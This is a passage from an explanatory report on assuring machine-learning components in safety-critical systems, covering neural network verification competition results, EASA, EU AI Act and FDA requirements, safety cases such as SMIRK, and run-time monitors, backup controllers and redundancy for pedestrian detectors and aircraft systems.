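which proves the requirement without any splitting, because the inputs cancel. The lines are still too high in places. At $z = 0$, for example, the line gives 0.5 and the unit outputs 0. These gaps accumulate over many layers, and the tools start splitting when the bound is too loose to decide the query. They run many of the resulting cases in parallel on a GPU.

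The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 94% of the queries in the main part of the competition. Almost a third of these came from a single set about small text classifiers, so results for particular kinds of network are more informative than the overall figure.

| Networks | Weights | Allowed changes | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of all five inputs | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
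| Aircraft component life | 60,000–262,000 | Ranges of sensor readings | 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | One pixel up to all pixels | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | Slight, all pixels | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 1 brightness level, all pixels | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
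| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Slight, all pixels | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of a network with 138 million weights, though some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change. It left 77 queries undecided for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The rows aren't directly comparable, however, because the organisers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets had removed the easiest queries.

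Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but an unsupported claim that none exists is much harder to check. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed here because most images with known counterexamples had been filtered out of the set.

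The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties, although its developers had an AI coding agent write it over two months. It would help a safety case if every verifier produced a proof that a separate, simpler program could check. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually.

### Why nobody can prove R7

This progress doesn't prove that the pedestrian detector meets R7, the requirement to find people up to 60 metres away. The verifier needs a precise description of the input set, which here is all camera images that show a person within 60 metres. Describing that set would require a complete specification of a pedestrian, which nobody knows how to write. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that complete verification of the operating domain isn't feasible for images and video. They add that shallow or linear models of simple sensor data don't have this difficulty.

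R7 also allows some misses, for example 1% of pedestrians. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat describes FRET, a NASA tool that turns written requirements into formal logic. Brat notes that FRET would need an extension to handle probabilistic requirements like R7. Even with that extension, someone would have to state how often each kind of image occurs.

Researchers therefore usually start from a labelled picture and prove that the answer stays the same under small changes to its pixels. One set of queries in the 2026 competition applied this approach to a simplified object detector with images of 52 × 52 pixels. The property to prove was that at least one of the detector's boxes still identified the object with enough confidence, and α,β-CROWN proved it for 66 of 72 queries. This property resembles what a car needs, but each proof covers only small changes to one picture.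 A picture of another person, or of the same person a second later, normally differs by far more than the proof allows.

NASA has also tried deriving properties from the trained network instead of having engineers write them. Brat describes a tool, Prophecy, that suggests regions of the network's inputs where a certain output seems guaranteed, then tries to prove the guarantee. Engineers still have to find out whether the region corresponds to anything in the operating domain.

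### Properties over generated scenes

Another way to deal with the missing description is to generate the images with a second network. Suppose a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a street scene with a pedestrian at that distance. The team can join the generator to the detector and treat the two as one network with five inputs. They can then state a precise property: the score is at least 0.5 for every distance from 5 to 60 metres and every setting of the other four numbers.

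The competition included a similar problem, in which a generator draws a vehicle ahead of the car and a network estimates that vehicle's distance. The largest combined network had 68 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties, which covered small ranges of the inputs, and found counterexamples to 12. In another set, a generator slanted handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 queries.

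These proofs cover changes far more interesting than pixel noise, but only for images that the generator can produce. A counterexample may be an image that no camera would record. Before the team can use such a proof in a safety case, it has to test the generator instead of the detector by comparing generated images with real ones, as it would for a simulator.

Physical models can replace the learned generator. The MetaRoom set uses a dense map of points in a room to calculate how the camera's image changes as the camera moves. Several tools proved 93 of its 100 properties. But the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres, which a car at 20 metres per second covers in half a microsecond. The set also gives the verifier only the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement. These ranges allow many images that the camera could never capture, which makes larger movements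 harder to verify.

### Proofs about the whole control loop

Even a long list of proved properties may not show that a system is safe. Each ACAS Xu property concerns one run of a network, but an aircraft receives new advice every second, and whether it avoids a collision depends on the whole sequence. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion.

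Researchers checked neural networks that advise aircraft on turns by working backwards from collisions. They started with all the positions and speeds at which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally at the same altitude, and calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier for each possible turn. They then ran the networks on those earlier states, rounded to a grid, and kept only the states in which the networks would have advised that turn. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier states remain, the rounded system can't reach a collision. If the remaining states lead back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins, the system can fail.

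The method found collisions, and with a finer grid it found some that also occurred in the original system without rounding. These collisions occurred even though Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every instruction immediately and a second aircraft that flies straight. With tighter limits on the first aircraft's speed, they proved the rounded version safe. The networks were an early prototype, so the result doesn't apply to the finished product, but it is a strong reason not to treat properties of a single run as proof of safety.

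For a loop that runs indefinitely, engineers can use a safety certificate, a function $B$ that assigns a number to each state $s$ of the system. The verifier has to show that

$$B(s) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; s \text{ is safe and } B(s') \le 0,$$

where $s'$ is the state one step later under the network's control. If the system starts with $B \le 0$, it then stays safe at every step. For a car approaching a stopped lorry, $B$ could be the braking distance minus the gap. At 20 metres per second, with braking at 8 m/s², the braking distance is $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres, so a gap of 30 metres gives $B = -5$. The verifier must show that from every such state the controller's next command still leaves the car enough room to stop.

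In the competition, three tools settled all 12 queries about certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, proving six and refuting six. Two tools settled all 80 queries about the stability of a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. A small neural network approximated the quadrotor's motion, so these proofs apply to the real aircraft only as far as the approximation is accurate. Similarly, the braking certificate assumes that the car knows the gap, so the proof doesn't apply if the detector misses the lorry.

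### Networks trained for verification

Developers can train networks in ways that make proofs easier. Adversarial training searches for the worst change to the input but may miss it, so certified training also uses intervals to calculate an upper limit on the loss over all permitted changes. It then adjusts the weights to reduce that limit. Simple bounds tend to be tight for the resulting network.

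Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way for the 2026 competition. The table shows results for four of them, each tested on 10,000 images. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classified correctly and for which the verifier proved that no permitted change alters the classification.

| Images and permitted change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
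| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| The same, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wider network may be no less robust than the narrower one. Its certified accuracy is 5.7 points lower, but the share of images without an answer is 7.7 points higher, so the verifier's time limit could explain the whole difference. Low accuracy is a bigger problem, because a car can't use a detector that is right only 57% of the time, however good its proofs are. Certified accuracy is also an average over test images, so even though each proof is exact, the team still needs statistics to estimate how often a proof would succeed on new images.

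### Where proof is practical now

Proof is a realistic option for modules with a few inputs that have physical meanings and a requirement that engineers can write as inequalities. Examples include collision advisories, simple controllers and networks that replace lookup tables. Proof is also realistic for some modules with more inputs. Collins Aerospace contributed the component-life networks in the table, which use 400 to 800 sensor values to predict how long an aircraft part will last. Their required properties include limits on how much the prediction may change when readings vary, and rules about whether it should rise or fall as readings increase. Seven tools settled all 62 queries. The 17 counterexamples are also useful because each gives the developers a specific input on which the network violates a required property.

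For the pedestrian detector, the team can prove how the ordinary code after the network behaves, and perhaps how a small learned braking controller behaves. It can also use a verifier to look for weak spots around selected images. To connect these results to R7, the team should write down what the controller's proof assumes about the detector, for example that the detector reports every person in the car's path at least 40 metres away. Road and image tests must then measure how often that assumption fails.

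## What do standards and regulators require an assessor to see?

An assessor has to compare the evidence, such as a proof about the braking controller or a measured miss rate for the detector, with what the rules for the product require. Laws bind the manufacturer. Standards set out agreed methods and are binding only if a law or contract refers to them. Guidance describes what a regulator or another expert body recommends. Most of the detail on the four properties is in guidance and in drafts that may still change.

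### What EASA asks for in aviation

Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper, from March 2024, is guidance that covers the four properties in unusual detail. EASA wrote it to give companies an early view of what the agency expects, and warns that following it doesn't guarantee approval. EASA can still refer to it in a particular certification project.

The paper consists largely of numbered objectives, most of them followed by a suggested way to meet them. Five of them bear directly on stability and implementation transparency:

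| Objective | What the applicant should provide | What the applicant has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LM-11, learning stability | An analysis of how changes in the training data, the starting weights or the settings affect the result | How many times to retrain, and how much variation is acceptable |
| LM-12, trained-model stability | Tests with expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the operating domain | How strong the noise should be, and how far the output may move |
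| LM-13, robustness | Tests in adverse conditions and with unfamiliar and adversarial inputs | What counts as a pass |
| IMP-06, preserved properties | A list of properties that must survive conversion to the chip, and a check that they did | Which properties to list |
| CM-01, configuration management | Version control, change control, problem reports and archives for data, models and tools | How long to keep the records |

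The objectives set no numerical thresholds, so the assessor has to judge the limits the applicant chose as well as the results. Suppose the detector's team retrains it three times, finds that accuracy varies by less than 0.1 percentage points, and declares the learning algorithm stable. This meets LM-11's requirement for an analysis, but equally accurate networks can disagree on a tenth of their test images. An assessor who knows that research would ask which pedestrians each version missed. A less experienced assessor may not, because LM-11 does not require the question.

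EASA is stricter about where the team has to test. The stability tests have to cover ordinary cases as well as edge and corner cases, and the team has to repeat the stability and robustness tests on the deployed program. It also has to analyse the differences between the training computer and the chip that runs the program, unless it verified all the model's properties on that chip. Finally, the team has to review its own verification work, for example by confirming that every requirement has a test and that someone has justified any unexpected result.

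EASA expects applicants to need specific verification methods for IMP-06, such as formal methods. For robustness, it considers formal methods promising but limited to local evaluations. Formal methods may be easier to apply to IMP-06, because proving that two programs compute nearly the same thing doesn't require defining what the model should recognise, such as a pedestrian.

The explainability (EXP) objectives require the applicant to identify who needs explanations, work out what each group needs (EXP-02) and choose methods that provide it (EXP-03). EASA treats EXP-02 and EXP-03 as additional support for the claim that the module has no unintended functions. For image networks, heat maps provide only weak support for this claim, given how poorly they separated flawed X-ray models from sound ones.

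Other EXP objectives cover what many engineers would call monitoring. The system should indicate a confidence level, check that its inputs lie within the operating domain, and record enough data for investigators to reconstruct an incident. An applicant could do all of this well without anyone understanding how the network recognises an aircraft, so when a supplier claims to meet the EXP objectives, the assessor should ask which ones.

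EASA also restricts where companies can use ML. In Issue 2, it doesn't anticipate approving ML for items at DAL A or B, the levels for failures that could destroy an aircraft or kill some of the people on board. It also rules out reducing an ML item's level below the one first assigned. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the initial limit is DAL D, because companies would find it harder to show that performance carries over to new data.

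The operating domain is defined before any of these tests are run. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) treats this definition and a description of how people will use the system as central to EASA's approach. If the definition omits a condition, the LM-12 and LM-13 tests may also omit it.

### From guidance to binding rules

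EASA has begun to turn this guidance into regulation. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI and covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. It responds to the EU AI Act, under which aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

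NPA 2025-07 is still a draft, so an assessor can't yet certify anything against it. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) described a two-stage process, with a three-month consultation on the first proposal and a second proposal planned for 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that comments on the first closed in March, and that by September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal, which will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

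EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be far away or absent.

mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes the operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. The team shows that an output occurred within conditions the system can handle, instead of tracing it to a requirement. This is a much weaker link than traceability. A wheelchair user on a sunny street is well within the detector's operating domain, so the proxy would not reveal that the detector can't recognise wheelchair users.

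The second idea is a "net safety benefit". If a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Issue 2 allowed no reduction for ML items. The change would help a system that prevents many accidents but occasionally causes one. Applicants would also provide less evidence about how the system was developed, so their estimate of the benefit would have to be very good.

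EASA has also told other aviation authorities how it would treat AI tools used in safety work. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, for example by checking every label that an AI labelling tool produces. A tool that people rely on without such verification, such as a verifier whose proofs nobody checks, would need qualification. The wrong answers in the verification competition are a good argument for this rule.

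ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard that should supply many of the missing methods, is also still a draft. It is due on 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE lists the working group's next meeting for 7 December. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from June, also gives the end of the year as the due date.

ED-324 covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that contain ML, and the group's work includes both airborne and ground equipment. A separate report will cover what the standard would need to add for reinforcement learning. That report, the worked use cases and the supporting information are due in June 2027. Companies that apply the standard as soon as it is published may therefore have to work without its official examples for six months.

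### Cars and other machines

The closest equivalent for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, before its members reach the agreement needed for a full international standard. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle, manage the datasets, test the system, and build a safety argument that they keep up to date after release. The document leaves the manufacturer to set the acceptable miss rate of a pedestrian detector through its own safety analysis.

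ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, applies to functional safety in general, including factories and railways. As a technical report, it is guidance and contains no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and methods to achieve them.
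- Class III: engineers can't identify suitable properties and methods either.

A small network that replaces a lookup table might come close to Class I, because a verifier can check it against written requirements. The pedestrian detector belongs in Class II at best. Its team can name the properties the detector should have, but the methods for showing that it has them are weaker than those for conventional code.

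The planned successor, TS 22440, would turn this material into a technical specification with requirements. ELISA still listed it as a draft in June 2026 and pointed to an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

None of these documents is law. The US rule on emergency braking is law, though regulators want to delay it until 2031, but it tests how a car behaves on a track. A car that stops for the test dummies could pass even if nobody understands its detector and the detector changes with every retraining.

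### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the broadest law in this area. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I.

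Article 13 of the EU AI Act is one of the two articles that concern the four properties most closely. It requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its outputs. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its robustness and the known circumstances that could make it unsafe. These requirements cover the information users receive, so a hospital could get excellent instructions for an X-ray network even if the developers can't explain how the network works.

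Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The instructions must declare the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, and the provider must protect the system against attacks such as adversarial examples (European Commission, *Article 15*).

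That phrase is the closest the article comes to addressing training stability, and it leaves much unspecified. For example, a retrained X-ray network could still find 95% of pneumonia cases but miss different patients, so its accuracy would be consistent even though its results for individual patients had changed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, without which "appropriate" has no numerical definition.

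Articles 13 and 15 don't apply directly to aircraft and cars. Under the amended aviation law, quoted in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts certain rules on AI safety components. Aviation keeps its own authorities and approval procedures. EU vehicle law has a similar arrangement, so the detector's manufacturer has to watch for changes to vehicle rules and can't just prepare for August 2028.

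The position of medical devices could also change. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a mechanism that lets the Commission limit how far the AI Act applies where product law already contains similar requirements for AI. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead.

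### Medical devices

Medical regulators have paid more attention to updates than most other regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its submission for a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. Congress created the legal basis for these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

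For an X-ray network, the plan might allow retraining with images from new scanners as long as sensitivity stays above 95% on a fixed test set and doesn't drop in any listed patient group. The assessor can then question the acceptance tests before anyone knows the results. A plan could also limit negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, but the manufacturer or the FDA would have to propose that limit.

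The International Medical Device Regulators Forum published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2025. They include using representative data, keeping test data independent of training data, testing under clinically relevant conditions, giving users clear information, and monitoring after release. These principles are also guidance. They are sensible but general, and do not specify, for example, how many times a manufacturer should retrain a model.

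### The frameworks side by side

The next table compares the published documents, including AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), guidance from the University of York. It leaves out NPA 2025-07, the proposed Issue 3, ED-324 and TS 22440 because they are drafts.

| Document and status | Interpretability | Implementation transparency | Stability | Testability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
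| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 (guidance) | Explanations suited to each audience, monitoring, recordings | Records of requirements, data and versions; properties preserved on the chip | Analysis of training; tests of the trained model and the deployed program | Tests for all pairs of operating conditions |
| EU AI Act (law, high-risk requirements apply later) | Outputs that users can interpret | Technical documentation and logs | Consistent accuracy and robustness | Tests against measures and thresholds set in advance |
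| ISO/PAS 8800 (published specification, not yet a full standard) | Possible support for the safety argument | Links from vehicle requirements to AI and data requirements | Evidence of robustness | Planned verification and validation |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (guidance) | Advice on transparency and explainability | Advice on adapting the development process | Advice on resilience to changed or hostile inputs | Advice on verification and validation |
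| FDA and international medical guidance | Clear information for users | Documented plan for changes | Acceptance tests for planned updates | Independent data, clinically relevant conditions |
| AMLAS (guidance) | No general requirement | Argument from hazards to the integrated module | Robustness requirements | Separate verification data |

Only EASA explicitly asks for an analysis of training stability. For interpretability, most of these documents require only information about a module or its outputs, which a manufacturer can provide without being able to explain how the network calculates those outputs.

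### SMIRK, from claim to evidence

Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to build the safety case for SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian braking system. AMLAS has six stages:

1. Define the module's role in the system and the safety requirements it receives.
2. Turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness.
3. Collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Train the model and record the decisions made along the way.
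5. Verify the model with data that the developers haven't used.
6. Integrate the model into the system and test it there.

Each stage produces documents and test results, and an argument that connects them.

SMIRK uses a radar to find objects on a collision course. A neural network then uses the camera image to classify each object as a pedestrian or not, and a second network rejects images that differ too much from the training data. The operating domain covers a single pedestrian on a straight rural road in clear daylight.

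The top claim is that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. "Imminent" and "pedestrian" are too vague to test, so Borg and colleagues derived numerical requirements for the pedestrian recognition module:

- It finds at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres.
- It produces false detections in no more than 0.1% of images.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses a pedestrian in at most one image.
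- It places each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- It processes at least ten images per second.

These numbers interact. If misses in successive images were independent, a detector with the permitted miss rate of 7% would miss a pedestrian in two or more of five images with probability

$$1 - 0.93^5 - 5 \times 0.07 \times 0.93^4 \approx 0.042.$$

That is four times the 1% allowed, so the sequence requirement is the stricter one. To meet it, the detector would need a miss rate of about 3.3%. If the network instead missed the same few pedestrians in every image, the rate would have to be 1%.

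The limit on false detections also depends on the rest of the system. At ten images per second, a 0.1% limit allows one false detection every 100 seconds, which would be intolerable if each one triggered the brakes. SMIRK brakes only if the radar also detects an object on a collision course. An assessor who looked at the camera module alone could easily think the limit too strict or too lax.

The 93% figure is weakly justified. Borg and colleagues took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance and found that their detector could achieve it, so tracing a requirement to this figure in a safety case does not show that the figure is safe. In a product, the number should come from the acceptable rate of injuries, as in the calculation for false braking.

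SMIRK's case is strongest on implementation transparency. The code and the safety case are both public, and a reader can follow the chain from the hazard to the requirements, the images and the tests. But the chain omits the network's weights, as it does for the detector's requirement R7.

The five-image rule directly limits the kind of output flicker that contributed to the Uber crash. Under the robustness requirements, the detector must also work whatever the pedestrian's pose, size and appearance. No finite set of simulated figures can establish that for every possible pedestrian, so the tests support a narrower claim about people who resemble those figures.

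The simulator also helps with testing. It provides each pedestrian's exact position, which gives the team a nearly perfect test oracle and labels that take almost no effort to produce. The team can also repeat a crossing with a different person or speed. But the result applies only to simulated images, and a manufacturer using a real camera would have to rebuild almost all of the argument about data.

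The case provides much less evidence about training stability, because it concerns one trained detector. AMLAS calls for a record of how developers trained the model, but not for them to train it repeatedly and compare which pedestrians each version misses. Interpretability also plays hardly any role, because the argument rests on requirements, data and tests and doesn't depend on anyone being able to explain why the network recognises a pedestrian.

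### A runway-sign classifier

In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev and colleagues describe a system that uses a camera and a neural network to find and read airport signs. They tried to fit the system to existing aviation standards, first at DAL D and then at the stricter DAL C, instead of building an argument from a new method such as AMLAS.

Starting at DAL D matters because at that level the aviation software standard doesn't require tests that execute every statement or a check of the code against detailed low-level requirements, the two demands that suit neural networks worst. The Collins Aerospace altitude network, whose compliance plan the FAA approved, was also at DAL D. Such projects are progress, but they succeed partly because the standard requires less evidence about the software's internal design.

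Dmitriev and colleagues used two dissimilar networks and additional data management to reach DAL C. Aviation engineers have long used such redundancy, which lets them develop each component less rigorously. The argument for the sign classifier depends on how often both networks misread the same sign. Rain on the lens or a partly hidden letter could easily confuse both. Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper could be a further obstacle, since it doesn't allow reduced assurance levels for ML items.

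The runway-sign project gives an aviation assessor a more familiar set of documents than SMIRK does, but SMIRK's argument makes it easier to see why each piece of evidence matters for safety. Both are research demonstrations, and an assessor who used either as a template would still have to ask for repeated training runs.

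## Can a module be safe without these properties?

A manufacturer might reply that an assessor doesn't need repeated training runs or a readable model. It could argue that the rest of the system can stop a bad output from causing harm, or that nobody needs to understand the module if its safety record is good enough.

### Monitors that watch the network

Even if nobody understands the detector's network and retraining changes it, the team can add a run-time monitor that raises an alarm when the network's confidence is low. The monitor will miss some errors, because networks can be confidently wrong.

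Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) measured how many unfamiliar images a monitor wrongly accepts in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They set the monitor's threshold so that it accepted 95% of images like those a CIFAR-10 classifier was trained on and raised false alarms on the other 5%. When it relied on the classifier's ordinary confidence, it also accepted 34.7% of images from an unfamiliar collection. Their method, which slightly alters each image and then rescales the classifier's scores, reduced this to 4.3%.

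That is a big improvement, but at ten images per second, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average. The team could wait for several alarms in a row, which delays the response, or make the monitor less sensitive, which lets more unfamiliar images through.

The unfamiliar images in such experiments also tend to differ greatly from the training images, whereas an image of a wheelchair user on an ordinary street does not. The National Academies explain that networks learn to represent only what their training task requires. If everyone in the training images was standing or walking, the network may not have learned to represent wheels or a seated posture, and the monitor may then fail to flag a wheelchair user as unusual.

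It is also hard to test a monitor that detects novel inputs. Once a team has collected examples of such inputs, it will usually want to train on them, and then they are no longer novel. The team can hold some back for testing, but the National Academies point out that nobody can check before release whether these resemble the novel inputs the system will meet later.

A monitor can also reject images that are familiar but difficult. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), described by Mohseni and colleagues, reports a method that could guarantee a 2% error rate on ImageNet with 99.9% probability, counting an answer as right if the correct class was among the network's top five. To achieve this, the network answered for only about 60% of the images. A hospital could send rejected images to a radiologist, but a car has to respond to every image within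 a fraction of a second.

Some monitors are also slow. Mohseni and colleagues describe a steering-network monitor that estimates uncertainty from 128 randomised runs per image, so processing ten images per second would require 1,280 runs per second.

Monitors work best when they can use something simpler than the camera. A satellite position and a clock are enough to check that the car is on a permitted road in daylight. Fog is harder to detect because the system may need computer vision to recognise it, and the monitor can then make the same kinds of mistakes as the detector.

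### Backup controllers and fixed limits

When a monitor raises an alarm, a backup controller can take over. The backup is a simple program, such as one that brakes the vehicle to a stop, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The car in the earlier braking example needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the system checks the gap to a stationary lorry every tenth of a second, the car travels two metres between checks, so the backup must take over at the first check that finds a gap below 27 metres.

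The safety proof for this design uses only the backup, the rule for switching to it and the measured gap, so it holds regardless of how a learned planner chooses its route or how much retraining changes the planner. For planners and controllers, the surrounding system can therefore provide much of the safety. But, like the braking certificate, this proof fails if the detector misses the lorry.

Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, was a backup of this sort. It succeeded in 17 of 20 simulations, but these were all versions of the Tempe crash, and a success rate in collisions doesn't measure how often the system would brake when there was no hazard.

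A safety envelope is a fixed set of permitted actions. An ordinary program checks each planned action and rejects any that falls outside it. For example, it can require a minimum distance to the car ahead:

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{u^2}{2B}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $u$ is the speed of the car ahead, $\rho$ is the reaction time, $b$ is the braking the car can rely on and $B$ is the hardest braking expected of the car ahead. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $b = 6$ m/s² and $B = 8$ m/s², the distance is

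$$10 + 33.3 - 25 = 18.3 \text{ metres}.$$

Anyone can check this rule, but it depends on an assumption about the car ahead. If that car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the last term becomes zero and the distance needed is 43.3 metres.

Real systems also have to choose between hazards. Waymo recalled its driverless cars twice in the first half of 2026 for faults that partly involved such choices. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it possibly couldn't cross but respond inadequately, slowing down without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that drove into motorway construction zones because they failed to recognise the zones or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

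Some functions have no safe state to fall back to. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup has to keep it flying. A car that stops in a live motorway lane may cause a crash. Handing control to the driver, as Mohseni and colleagues suggest, requires an attentive driver, which a driverless taxi doesn't have. The National Academies recommend a more gradual response. A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and keep approaching, which may let it recognise the object. This works only if the detector registers that something is there.

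### Adding a second detector

Redundant modules do the same job with different designs or sensors. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and report a nonexistent pedestrian in 0.1% of images, the benefit of using both depends on how the car combines their outputs and whether their errors coincide.

| The car brakes if | Errors | Missed pedestrians | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
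| Either detector reports a person | Independent | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Either detector reports a person | Identical | 1% | 0.1% |
| Both report a person | Independent | 2% | 0.0001% |
| Both report a person | Identical | 1% | 0.1% |

SMIRK is closer to the second rule because it needs both its radar and its camera network, so a miss by either one prevents braking. An assessor of a system with redundant sensors should therefore ask which kind of error the redundancy reduces.

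Choosing a different network architecture may not make the errors independent. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared which images various classifiers and people got wrong. The networks made errors on the same images far more often than their accuracy alone would predict, even when their architectures differed. The overlap between networks and people was only slightly above chance. This is a good reason to pair a camera with radar or lidar instead of with a second camera network, though heavy rain can affect several sensors at once.

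These protections move the need for the four properties to the monitor, the backup and the switching rule, which are often simpler and therefore easier to assess. But a learned monitor, like the detector it checks, needs evidence about its training stability and miss rate.

### Medicine uses treatments nobody fully understands

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that it can be a mistake to insist on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it remains unclear why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that such drugs help patients justifies using them.

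London also argues that medical theories are often incomplete and can make a useless treatment seem sensible. For example, drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats once seemed an obvious way to prevent deaths after a heart attack. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients who took them died at a higher rate than patients who took a placebo. London therefore thinks that careful validation matters more than an explanation when causal knowledge is weak. But he would limit each AI system to tasks for which validation has shown it to be accurate and reliable.

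This argument seriously challenges Rudin's case for interpretable models, and it is right that post-hoc explanations, like medical theories, can be plausible but wrong. But the results of a drug trial still apply to next year's tablets because they contain the same molecule, while a retrained network is more like a new drug. Trials also measure what happens to patients, whereas most tests of diagnostic networks only compare outputs with labels.

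*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case that shows why that difference matters. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. They scored each model by the chance that it assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. A neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77.

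Another model, made of readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because the hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A system that sent them home because of their low predicted risk could have killed them. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use the network on patients.

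More historical data from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the prediction was accurate for patients who received intensive care. A trial of the system in use would have revealed it, as London could reply, but only by putting patients with asthma at risk. The researchers found the problem without that risk by reading a rule.

### Waymo's record

Driverless taxis are the best current example of a good record. Waymo compared its cars' crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives approximate crash counts.

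| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
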